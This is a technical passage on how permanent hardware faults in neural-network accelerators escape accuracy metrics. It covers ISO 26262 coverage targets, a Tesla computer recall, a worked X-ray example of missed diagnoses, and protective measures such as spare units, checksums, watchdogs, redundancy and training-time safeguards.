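At level D, the target is at least 99%. If the safety-related hardware has a total fault rate of 1,000 FIT, at most 10 FIT may come from faults that can cause harm on their own and that no protection catches.

The second measure concerns latent faults. A latent fault does no harm by itself but stays hidden until another fault makes it dangerous. For example, a broken error checker has no effect while the memory is healthy, but it lets the next memory error pass unnoticed. The formula is

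latent-fault coverage = 1 − (rate of latent faults / remaining fault rate),

where the remaining rate excludes the uncovered dangerous faults from the first measure. The target at level D is at least 90%. In the same example, at most 99 of the remaining 990 FIT may come from latent faults.

These targets explain why critical functions often run on duplicated processors. *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems*, by Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, notes that the standard requires independent redundancy for the most critical functions, so that a single fault can't cause a failure. The targets also explain why chips need to be tested inside the vehicle, since aging can cause new permanent faults in driver-assistance GPUs during use, according to *Using STLs for Effective In-Field Test of GPUs* (2023).

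The time limit depends on how long the vehicle can tolerate a fault before a hazard may occur. ISO 26262 calls this the fault-tolerant time interval. The protections work in time only if

time to detect the fault + time to reach a safe state < fault-tolerant time interval.

Engineers have to derive the interval for each hazard, since the standard does not set one for all vehicles. It can be very short at high speed. If a function can tolerate a fault for 200 milliseconds, and switching to the backup takes 150, a watchdog has less than 50 milliseconds to detect a stall. A watchdog with a limit of one second would still detect every stall, but too late for the backup to take over within the 200 milliseconds.

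None of these measures includes the share of images that a network labels correctly. Suppose a car maker replaces a network that recognizes 95% of pedestrians with one that recognizes 99%, and keeps the same chip and protections. The car should become safer, but its failure rate, fault coverage and time limit could all stay the same. A very accurate network could also run on a chip that fails to meet the target for any of these measures.

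Accuracy tests can still provide indirect evidence. If engineers show that a stuck low-order bit never makes the car behave dangerously, they can argue that the fault is safe and leave it out of the rate of dangerous faults. Showing that average accuracy hardly changes is not enough to establish this.

The failure rate is hard to calculate for permanent faults. Omland and colleagues split the risk into the probability that a program encounters the fault and the probability that it then fails. The first probability depends on which circuits the accelerator uses. In their example, a program multiplies matrices ten times, and each multiplication uses four of 16 systolic arrays, so there are about 10⁴⁶ ways to assign the work. They suggest calculating a best and a worst case, which gives a range rather than one failure rate to compare with the limit.

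ISO 26262 covers only functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs. In the Pony.ai study, Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from nominal safety, which concerns whether a car without such failures makes safe decisions in time. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system isn't good enough at its task, such as a network that fails to recognize an unusual vehicle.

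A permanent fault can involve both kinds of safety, since a defective chip can make a good network fail to recognize a pedestrian. Testing the chip and the network separately might miss this failure. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) makes the related criticism that research on self-driving cars often neglects timing because it emphasizes accuracy.

### Tesla's recall over short circuits

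In January 2025, Tesla recalled 239,382 cars in the United States because the main computer board could short-circuit. The recall covered certain Model 3, S, X and Y cars from model years 2023 to 2025. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) to the US road safety regulator estimates that 2% of the recalled cars, about 4,800, had the defect.

Tesla noticed a rise in computer replacements in November 2024. It traced the failures to certain hardware running certain software versions in cold weather. When the car powered up, current could flow in the wrong direction and short one or both of the components that supply power to the board. By December 30, Tesla had received 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports, but it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths.

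The one lost function the documents describe is the rearview camera display, which went blank when the driver shifted into reverse. The car therefore no longer met the federal standard for rear visibility, and NHTSA, the regulator, gives the same reason for the recall in its summary. The driver could still look over a shoulder and use the mirrors.

Software helped cause the damage, and an update that changed the power-up sequence prevented it in other cars. The update could not repair boards that had already shorted, so Tesla had to replace those computers.

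Some cars appear to have lost more than the rearview image. Tesla's dealer instructions, *Update Vehicle Software or Replace Car Computer* (2025), identify the boards as Hardware 4 computers and list four alerts that call for a replacement. The names of two alerts refer to faults in the fuses for "autopilot", Tesla's driver-assistance system, and the names of the other two refer to the cameras' power supply. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reported that the entire computer failed and that Tesla named only the camera because its loss broke a safety rule.

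Even if Electrek is right, the recall is not evidence that a defect made a neural network give wrong answers. The short circuits were in the power supply, and if the whole computer failed, the network had no power to run. The documents contain no reports of missed obstacles or false steering commands, and no information on whether driver assistance stopped working or whether any car lost it while moving.

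The recall shows that permanent hardware damage can affect thousands of car computers, and that drivers may first notice the damage when a function is missing. The recall provides no estimate of how often accelerators in cars produce silent errors, which are unlikely to lead to warranty claims.

### Medical devices

There is little direct evidence about how permanent accelerator faults affect medical diagnosis. Researchers usually test faulty accelerators with networks that label photographs, read digits, drive cars or generate text, so most conclusions about diagnosis are drawn by analogy with those tasks. A medical device that uses the same chip should have similar physical faults, but their effects may differ. A network that searches an X-ray for a small tumor could be more sensitive to the loss of a few pixels than one that recognizes a cat filling half the picture.

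The harm a stall causes also depends on the task. If a computer takes ten extra minutes to analyze a routine scan, the patient may never notice. A ten-minute stall in a heart monitor could be fatal, because the monitor has to detect a dangerous rhythm while doctors can still treat it.

Medical device standards approach hardware faults differently from ISO 26262. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to identify hazards and judge the likelihood and severity of harm. IEC 60601-1, which covers electrical medical equipment, requires a device to remain safe if a single fault occurs. Neither sets a general limit in FIT for a computing chip, so a manufacturer has to recognize a hidden hardware error as a hazard before it can control the risk.

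### The same patients missed every time

Suppose an accelerator cuts each chest X-ray into tiles and copies them into different parts of a buffer. A stuck control signal blocks every write to the part that holds one tile, so that part contains only zeros and the network always receives a blank area in the same place. The accelerator still finishes on time and reports no error, so the fault could be hard to recognize.

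The hospital scans 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a suspicious spot on a lung. On a healthy chip, the network finds 90 of the 100 and correctly clears 9,400 of the 9,900 people without one. Its accuracy is

(90 + 9,400) / 10,000 = 94.90%.

Ten of the 100 spots are in the area that the faulty chip leaves blank. The healthy chip would have found nine of them, but the faulty chip finds none. If nothing else changes, accuracy becomes

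(81 + 9,400) / 10,000 = 94.81%.

Accuracy has fallen by only 0.09 percentage points, and chance differences between two groups of 10,000 patients could easily be larger. But the network now finds 81% of spots instead of 90%, and it finds none of the spots in the blank area, where it used to find 90%.

Accuracy could even rise. The healthy chip gave 500 false alarms. If 50 of them came from the area that is now blank, they would disappear too, and accuracy would be

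(81 + 9,450) / 10,000 = 95.31%.

The faulty chip would then score higher than the healthy one while missing nine more patients.

Repeat scans processed by the same chip would not help these nine patients if the spot appeared in the same place, because the permanent fault would make the network miss it every time. Suppose instead that a transient fault gave the network an independent 10% chance of missing each of the 90 detectable spots on each scan. The network would also miss an average of nine spots in the first round, but it would miss only about one of the 90 in both of the first two rounds and about 0.1 in all of the first three.

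Running the network twice on one scan has the same weakness. Jha and colleagues point out in the DiverseAV paper that two copies of a program given the same input on the same faulty hardware will produce the same wrong output, so a doctor could learn nothing about the blank area from their agreement. A doctor who examined the original image might still find the spot, unless the hospital used the network to choose which images doctors see.

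The fault would be much easier to find if the hospital recorded where on the image each confirmed spot was. A healthy network that detects 90% of spots would have only a one in ten billion chance of missing all ten spots in the blank area, assuming that the misses are independent. The hospital would also need to get the true diagnoses from another source, such as later scans or biopsies, because the faulty system would have marked those patients as healthy.

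## Trials of protective measures

A hospital that compares its diagnostic system's results with later biopsies may discover a permanent fault, but only after the system has missed some diagnoses. Researchers have tried many ways to correct the errors or find the defect sooner. Most of this work protects the arithmetic units, and much less deals with the circuits whose faults make an accelerator stall.

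### Bypassing faulty units

The simplest way to deal with a faulty processing element is to leave it out. Zhang and colleagues added a bypass to each element of their 256 by 256 array, which can send the partial sum from the element above straight to the one below. The network then behaves as if every weight assigned to the faulty element were zero. Loading a zero weight would not work as well, because a stuck bit in the partial sum adds its error whatever the weight is.

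With up to 25% of the units faulty, bypassing alone kept accuracy close to normal on the digit and speech tasks. AlexNet did much worse, partly because one faulty unit removes a whole channel of a filter. The researchers therefore retrained the remaining weights while holding the bypassed ones at zero. With half of the units faulty, the retrained digit and speech networks again had close to normal accuracy, and AlexNet's accuracy fell by 8%.

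The bypasses add about 9% to the area and do not slow the chip down. Retraining AlexNet took about an hour, or 12 minutes with slightly lower accuracy. But each chip has its own pattern of defects and needs its own retraining, so 10,000 chips at 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours. Zhang and colleagues assumed that factory tests had located every faulty unit, and they left defects from aging for later work.

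Retraining causes another problem in cars. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2021) point out in *HyCA* that a critical network has to pass certification tests before a manufacturer can change it, and that retraining can't guarantee the original accuracy for every pattern of faults.

### Redoing the work on spare units

*HyCA* leaves the network unchanged and reassigns the faulty units' work to spares. Older designs do this too, but each of their spares can replace only a unit in its own row or column. Suppose a 32 by 32 array has one spare per row and ten faulty units at random positions. The chance that all ten are in different rows is only about 22%, so the repair usually fails even though there are 22 more spares than faulty units.

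In *HyCA*, 32 spare multipliers can do the work of any unit in the main array. A table stores the row and column of each faulty unit. The main array computes as usual, including with its faulty units, while small memories keep copies of the inputs and weights. The spares start 32 clock cycles later, redo the faulty units' calculations and overwrite the wrong results in the output buffer.

In simulations, the spare units restored the array without any slowdown when up to 32 units (3.13%) were faulty. When the spares cannot cover all the faults, the chip has to switch off whole columns and becomes slower. Without protection, the accuracy of ResNet-18 mostly fell to zero once more than 1% of the units were faulty. The design took up less area than older designs, largely because it does not need a switch at every unit.

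The spares can also search for new defects by repeating a small part of each unit's work in turn. A full scan of the 32 by 32 array takes 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,056 clock cycles, less time than any layer of the four test networks takes. In a 128 by 128 array, only 5 of ResNet's 21 layers last long enough for a full scan, so a wrong result could reach the next layer before the scan finds the fault.

Liu, Chu and colleagues protect only the array and assume that error-correcting codes protect the buffers. Their repair also adds control circuits, including an address generator that could overwrite a correct result if it were defective.

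### Working around a stuck bit

*Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* proposes keeping the faulty unit in use and changing the numbers that pass through it. A bit stuck at 0 does no harm if it should be 0 anyway. In a 32-bit floating-point number, the top exponent bit is 1 only for values of 2 or more. If that bit is stuck at 0, a 3 becomes nearly 0. But if the accelerator first divides all the values by 4, the 3 becomes 0.75 and passes through unchanged, and the accelerator can multiply the result by 4 afterward.

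Stuck sign bits need other methods:

- If the fault is in the link that carries partial sums, the accelerator scales the sums to between −1 and 1 and adds 1, so that they are never negative. (For a sign bit stuck at 1, it subtracts 1 instead.)
- If the fault is in a weight register, the accelerator swaps two rows so that a weight with the right sign lands there. If no weight in the column has that sign, it reverses the signs of the whole column and corrects the output later.

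The researchers handled faults in the highest bits of the fraction by fine-tuning the network in a simulation that included the fault. With 32-bit numbers, this raised the accuracy of VGG16, an image network, from 71.3–72.1% to 72.2–72.9%. Without the fault, it was 72.7%.

These methods need no new hardware, but in simulation they made inference 17.8% slower on average. They also need a self-test to locate the fault first, and they handle only one stuck bit at a time.

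More seriously, the paper's list of remedies includes none for exponent bits stuck at 1, which can make numbers enormous. Scaling fixes exponent bits stuck at 0, but these had little effect on accuracy in most of the paper's tests. The results section contradicts the list by describing a recovery in accuracy from 0.1% to 72.7% with what appears to be an exponent bit stuck at 1.

### Checksums on matrix products

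Checksums can detect a wrong product even if nobody knows where the defect is. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, explain the principle, which is that the hardware can calculate the sum of each row and column of a matrix product in two ways. Suppose an accelerator multiplies these two matrices, with a semicolon between the rows:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *A* × *B* = [19 22; 43 50].

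The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by *B* gives the expected column sums of the product: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by these sums gives the expected row sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Now suppose a fault turns the 22 into 86.

| Sum | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 41 | 105 |
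| Row 2 | 93 | 93 |
| Column 1 | 62 | 62 |
| Column 2 | 72 | 136 |

The mismatches show that the error is in row 1, column 2, and that the value is 64 too high. Subtracting 64 restores the 22.

Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices ordinarily takes *n*³ multiplications, and the checks add 2*n*², an increase of 2/*n*. This doubles the number of multiplications when *n* is 2 and adds 0.8% when *n* is 256. The total overhead is higher because the hardware also has to calculate and compare the sums. Liu, Gao and colleagues call the basic method's overhead "non-trivial" and describe versions that reduce it.

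A permanent fault can defeat half of the check. Suppose a stuck bit in a weight register changes the 6 in *B* to 70. The second column of the product is then 86 and 242, which add up to 328. If the hardware calculates the expected sum with the same register, it gets 4 × 70 + 6 × 8 = 328, and the column check passes. The row check still finds the error if the sums of *B* come from the correct weights. But it flags both rows, and the column check flags no column, so the hardware can't locate the values to correct.

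Checksums also miss some addressing errors. If the DMA unit loads the wrong part of an image before the hardware adds up the rows and columns, every sum will match.

None of these four methods can restore a stalled controller, because they all rely on it to load the data, step through the layer and report the end of the job. If the start signal never reaches the array, the accelerator produces no output even when every processing element works, and the hardware never compares checksums.

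### Watchdogs and address checks

A watchdog needs little more than a counter that resets whenever the accelerator makes progress. At 1 GHz, a 34-bit counter is enough for a ten-second limit. Adding a minimum time lets the watchdog catch jobs that end too early, but it still can't detect a wrong answer that arrives on time.

A watchdog may also miss a stall in another part of the chip. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues injected faults only into the data preparation stage of the Belle II trigger, the watchdog in the neural network stage never raised an alarm. The existing checks classified about 71% of these runs as unreadable packets and 29% as timeouts, but monitors between the stages showed that 57% of the runs had stalled at the preparation stage's output.

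Designers can protect instruction memory with the same error-correcting codes they use for data. A code that corrects one wrong bit and detects two needs 9 check bits for a 128-bit VTA instruction, or 7% more memory. Based on Gongye and Fei's results, protecting a bit of instruction code would prevent roughly 70 to 100 times as many serious failures as protecting a bit of weights and biases, although their network was tiny. The code does not help if a faulty fetch unit or decoder changes a correct instruction after it leaves the memory.

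A range check can stop a DMA unit from overwriting other programs' data. Before each transfer, the hardware checks that

start of region ≤ address and address + length ≤ end of region.

In the earlier example of a board with 1 GiB of memory, a stuck bit moves a write by 16 MiB. If the permitted region is 4 MiB long, the check blocks the write. The accelerator can then report an error at once, so the host doesn't read old scores or wait for a transfer that never ends.

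The check catches more address errors when the region is smaller. An address on this board has 30 bits. If a 4 MiB region starts at a multiple of its own size, an error in any of the 22 lowest bits leaves the address inside the region. With a 4 KiB region, which is enough for a thousand 32-bit scores, only errors in the 12 lowest bits do. An error that stays inside the region can still scramble the network's own results, but it can't damage another program's data. The check also has to come after the defect, because it can't catch an address that changes between the check and memory.

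### Three copies and a vote

Triple modular redundancy can hide both wrong results and stalls, at least in theory. Three copies of a circuit do the same work, and a voter passes on the majority result. If each copy fails independently with probability *p*, the vote fails with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 1%, this is 0.03%, about 34 times lower. The voter must be able to go ahead with two results, or one stalled copy would stall all three.

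The difficulties Xu and colleagues had with this method appeared in both their experiments and the mathematical models in *Reliability Evaluation and Analysis of FPGA-Based Neural Network Acceleration System*. Sotiropoulos and colleagues reported that triplicating the critical modules reduced failures only slightly, because some of the logic came from the FPGA's vendor and the designers could not access it to triplicate it.

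If, for example, 80 of every 100 failures start in the vendor's logic, protecting everything else perfectly still leaves those 80. The number of injected faults may also have limited the benefit. If each of three copies independently fails 30% of the time, a majority vote still fails 21.6% of the time, and at 50% it is no better than a single copy.

Some designs are too large to triplicate. The network stage of the Belle II trigger uses all of the FPGA's dedicated arithmetic blocks and about half of its look-up tables. Sotiropoulos and colleagues rule out triplication because three copies would not fit on one chip, and spreading them over several chips would make the trigger miss its deadline.

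In a triplicated circuit, two healthy copies can outvote one with a permanent fault indefinitely, but if a second copy fails, there may be no majority. On an FPGA, designers often combine triplication with scrubbing, which regularly reloads the configuration. Scrubbing does not repair physical defects, so the system should report any copy that keeps losing the vote.

### When a reset does not help

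A reset clears a flipped bit but leaves a physical defect in place. If the wire for the "finished" signal is broken, the accelerator will run the job again and stall at the same step.

A reset can help distinguish permanent faults from transient ones. Suppose transient faults stall a chip once per 1,000 hours on average. After a reset, the chance of another transient stall within an hour is about 0.1%, so a second stall in that time points to a lasting cause. That cause could also be a software bug, which the operator can check for by running the same job on another chip.

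If a job that failed on one chip succeeds on another, the operator should stop using the first chip, even if it later passes a test. A delay fault may disappear when the chip cools during a restart and return when it heats up. Slowing the clock sometimes makes such a chip usable because each signal has more time to arrive, but it doesn't help if a wire is completely broken.

### Finding defects in service

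All of these responses depend on detecting the defect. A built-in self-test uses circuits on the chip to send known patterns through the logic and compare the results with the correct ones. *Algorithmic Strategies* relies on such a test and cites work in which the test detected 100% of stuck-at faults. That level of detection is easier to achieve in a regular grid of multipliers than in a controller with many rarely used states.

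Software can also test a chip without extra hardware. *Using STLs for Effective In-Field Test of GPUs* presents 18 small programs that run chosen numbers through each part of a GPU core. Each thread combines its results into one number, called a signature, and the GPU or the host compares it with a stored correct value. Developers can often split the programs into pieces that fit into the GPU's idle periods. Because the programs run at normal speed, they can also reveal delay faults.

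In a simulated GPU core, the test programs detected up to 92.6% of stuck-at faults. The researchers estimated a total fault rate of 10.08 FIT, of which 0.57 FIT came from dangerous faults that the tests missed. By the ISO 26262 formula, the coverage is 1 − 0.57 / 10.08, or about 94%. That is enough for safety level B but not for level D, which requires 99%.

Coverage was only moderate for some controllers, but their control logic is so small that this barely affected the average. If a controller contains 2% of the possible faults and the tests find none of them, total coverage can still be 98%. The tests also left out the memory controllers, which were not part of the simulated core. A running watchdog detects control faults that make the test program hang.

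In 2019, Jagannadha and colleagues proposed an in-system test for Nvidia's Drive AGX vehicle computers. According to *Using STLs for Effective In-Field Test of GPUs*, the test combines circuits of the kind used for factory tests with software-configurable structures, so it can detect and diagnose faults during the computer's working life. The paper objects that developing and integrating all the parts takes a massive effort, and that factory-style tests are not always available in the field and may take too long for many applications.

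If a car tests its computer only when it starts, a fault that appears ten minutes into a drive can go undetected until the next start. Continuous monitoring avoids this gap. In *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*, Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026) look for faults during normal operation by measuring voltages on the chip, because conventional methods often miss faults in logic.

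Another option is to run the same task on two computers and compare the outputs. A defect in one of them is likely to cause a mismatch. With a time limit, the comparison also detects stalls. This method needs at least twice as much hardware and doesn't show which computer is wrong, so a car needs a third result to compare or a safe way to stop. The two computers must do their calculations in the same order, or the comparison must allow for small rounding differences.

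Data centers can withdraw a suspect chip and use a spare, as Meta does. But because most chips are healthy, even a good test can flag more healthy chips than defective ones. At Google's estimated rate, 100 of every 100,000 chips cause silent errors. If a test detects half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy chips, the operator withdraws 50 defective chips and about 100 healthy ones. A second test would clear most of the healthy chips, but it could also clear a defective one that produces an error only every few weeks.

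### Safeguards for training

Xia and colleagues developed TrainSDC, a defense for training that protects different parts of the calculation in different ways. Errors in queries and keys do lasting harm but are hard to detect later, so the software calculates these values twice. It then compares a 128-bit fingerprint of each set of results, which avoids storing both sets in full.

For other errors in the forward pass, the software measures how much the numbers grow or shrink in selected layers. It compares each GPU's measurement with the median of the others, because all of them use the same weights at the same step. If either check raises an alarm, the software discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

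In the backward pass, TrainSDC multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ (32,768) and divides them by the same number before the update. This scaling changes the effect of a flipped bit. For example, a BF16 gradient of 0.000001 has the exponent bits 01101011. If the bit worth 16 flips from 0 to 1, the gradient becomes 65,536 times larger. After the multiplication, the exponent bits are 01111010, and flipping the same bit makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does much less damage.

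Xia and colleagues compared TrainSDC with five other safeguards on six GPUs. Two are simple checks, one for sudden jumps in the loss and one for NaNs and infinities. ATTNChecker (2025) uses checksums to correct extreme errors in attention, and LLMFT (2025) uses a trained fault detector. The fifth, from Altenbernd and colleagues (2026), checks for abnormal changes in the size of weight updates and gradients. The table shows the results when each fault corrupted 100,000 values. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, then for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion.

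| Safeguard | Extra time per step | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss check | Almost none | 27.6 / 36.3 |
| NaN and infinity check | Almost none | 28.6 / 36.9 |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65% / 36.70% | 25.4 / 37.1 |
| LLMFT | 13.50% / 5.62% | 22.2 / 29.5 |
| Update check | 12.10% / 11.20% | 1.25 / 1.14 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | 0.17 / 0.18 |

An overhead of 1.65% would add about 21 hours to a 54-day training job, and 6.76% would add more than three and a half days. TrainSDC clearly kept perplexity closest to normal, but Xia and colleagues designed it around the kind of fault they tested, and ATTNChecker protects only attention.

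When each fault corrupted only 10 values, the comparison between GPUs caught 35% of the faults on Llama and 15% on Qwen. The final models were still almost normal, mostly because scaling the gradients limited the damage. Scaling alone failed with 100,000 corrupted values because some numbers became infinite.

All of these tests used transient faults, and a permanent one would weaken the defense. If a GPU calculates the queries twice on the same broken multiplier, it may get the same wrong result both times, and the fingerprints will match. Repeating a step doesn't help either if the defect is still there. In the experiments, the software turned off fault injection for the repeat, which can't be done with a real defect. The comparison between GPUs is more promising because it uses other chips as a reference and can identify the faulty one.

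Other recent systems do more to deal with permanent faults. Xia and colleagues describe two of them. SpareTrain (2026) runs the full calculation twice, using idle GPU time to reduce the overhead. AEGIS (2026) detects silent errors during training and identifies the faulty GPUs, which operators can then remove. A second calculation should run on a different chip to expose a permanent fault reliably.

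### The cost of hardening

Using three copies of a whole chip takes at least three times the area. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) warns that triplication with frequent scrubbing can also affect speed, power use and the amount of hardware needed. Of the 47 papers in that survey, 15 discussed radiation and only five included any protection against its effects, although spacecraft are more likely than most systems to need it.

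Designers may need to protect only the few structures that cause most stalls. Xu and colleagues call the DMA unit, the control unit and the instruction memory the most fragile parts of the accelerator and conclude that these "need to be hardened". Protecting them could take little chip area. Control circuits occupy 2% of the first TPU, so two more copies would add 4% to the chip's area, plus the area of the voters. Copying the DMA units and instruction memory would add somewhat more.

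Designers who choose what to protect by accuracy alone could easily overlook these structures. Liu, Gao and colleagues describe designs that triplicate only the layers most sensitive to errors. This saves hardware, but a ranking based on wrong outputs gives low priority to a circuit whose faults often stop the accelerator from producing any output but seldom change the output it does produce.

The evidence for the reply is fairly good for accelerators that follow a fixed list of instructions, because separate experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Gongye and Fei point to similar weak spots.

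The reply is weaker for GPUs, because faults in general registers and integer arithmetic units often stop a GPU too, and a GPU has far more of these than it has schedulers. The Belle II study is also less encouraging, because the two stages that Sotiropoulos and colleagues would harden first contain 78% of the design's signals. The crucial control signals may be a small part of those stages, but the researchers did not analyze them separately.

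Even where a few structures cause most stalls, protecting them may not prevent most stalls. Xu and colleagues' trial of triple redundancy came closest to testing this, but it achieved little because the designers could not change the vendor's logic. A company that designs its whole chip could test selective protection without this limitation. It could harden only the DMA unit, the control unit and the instruction memory, inject the same permanent faults as before, and count the remaining stalls.
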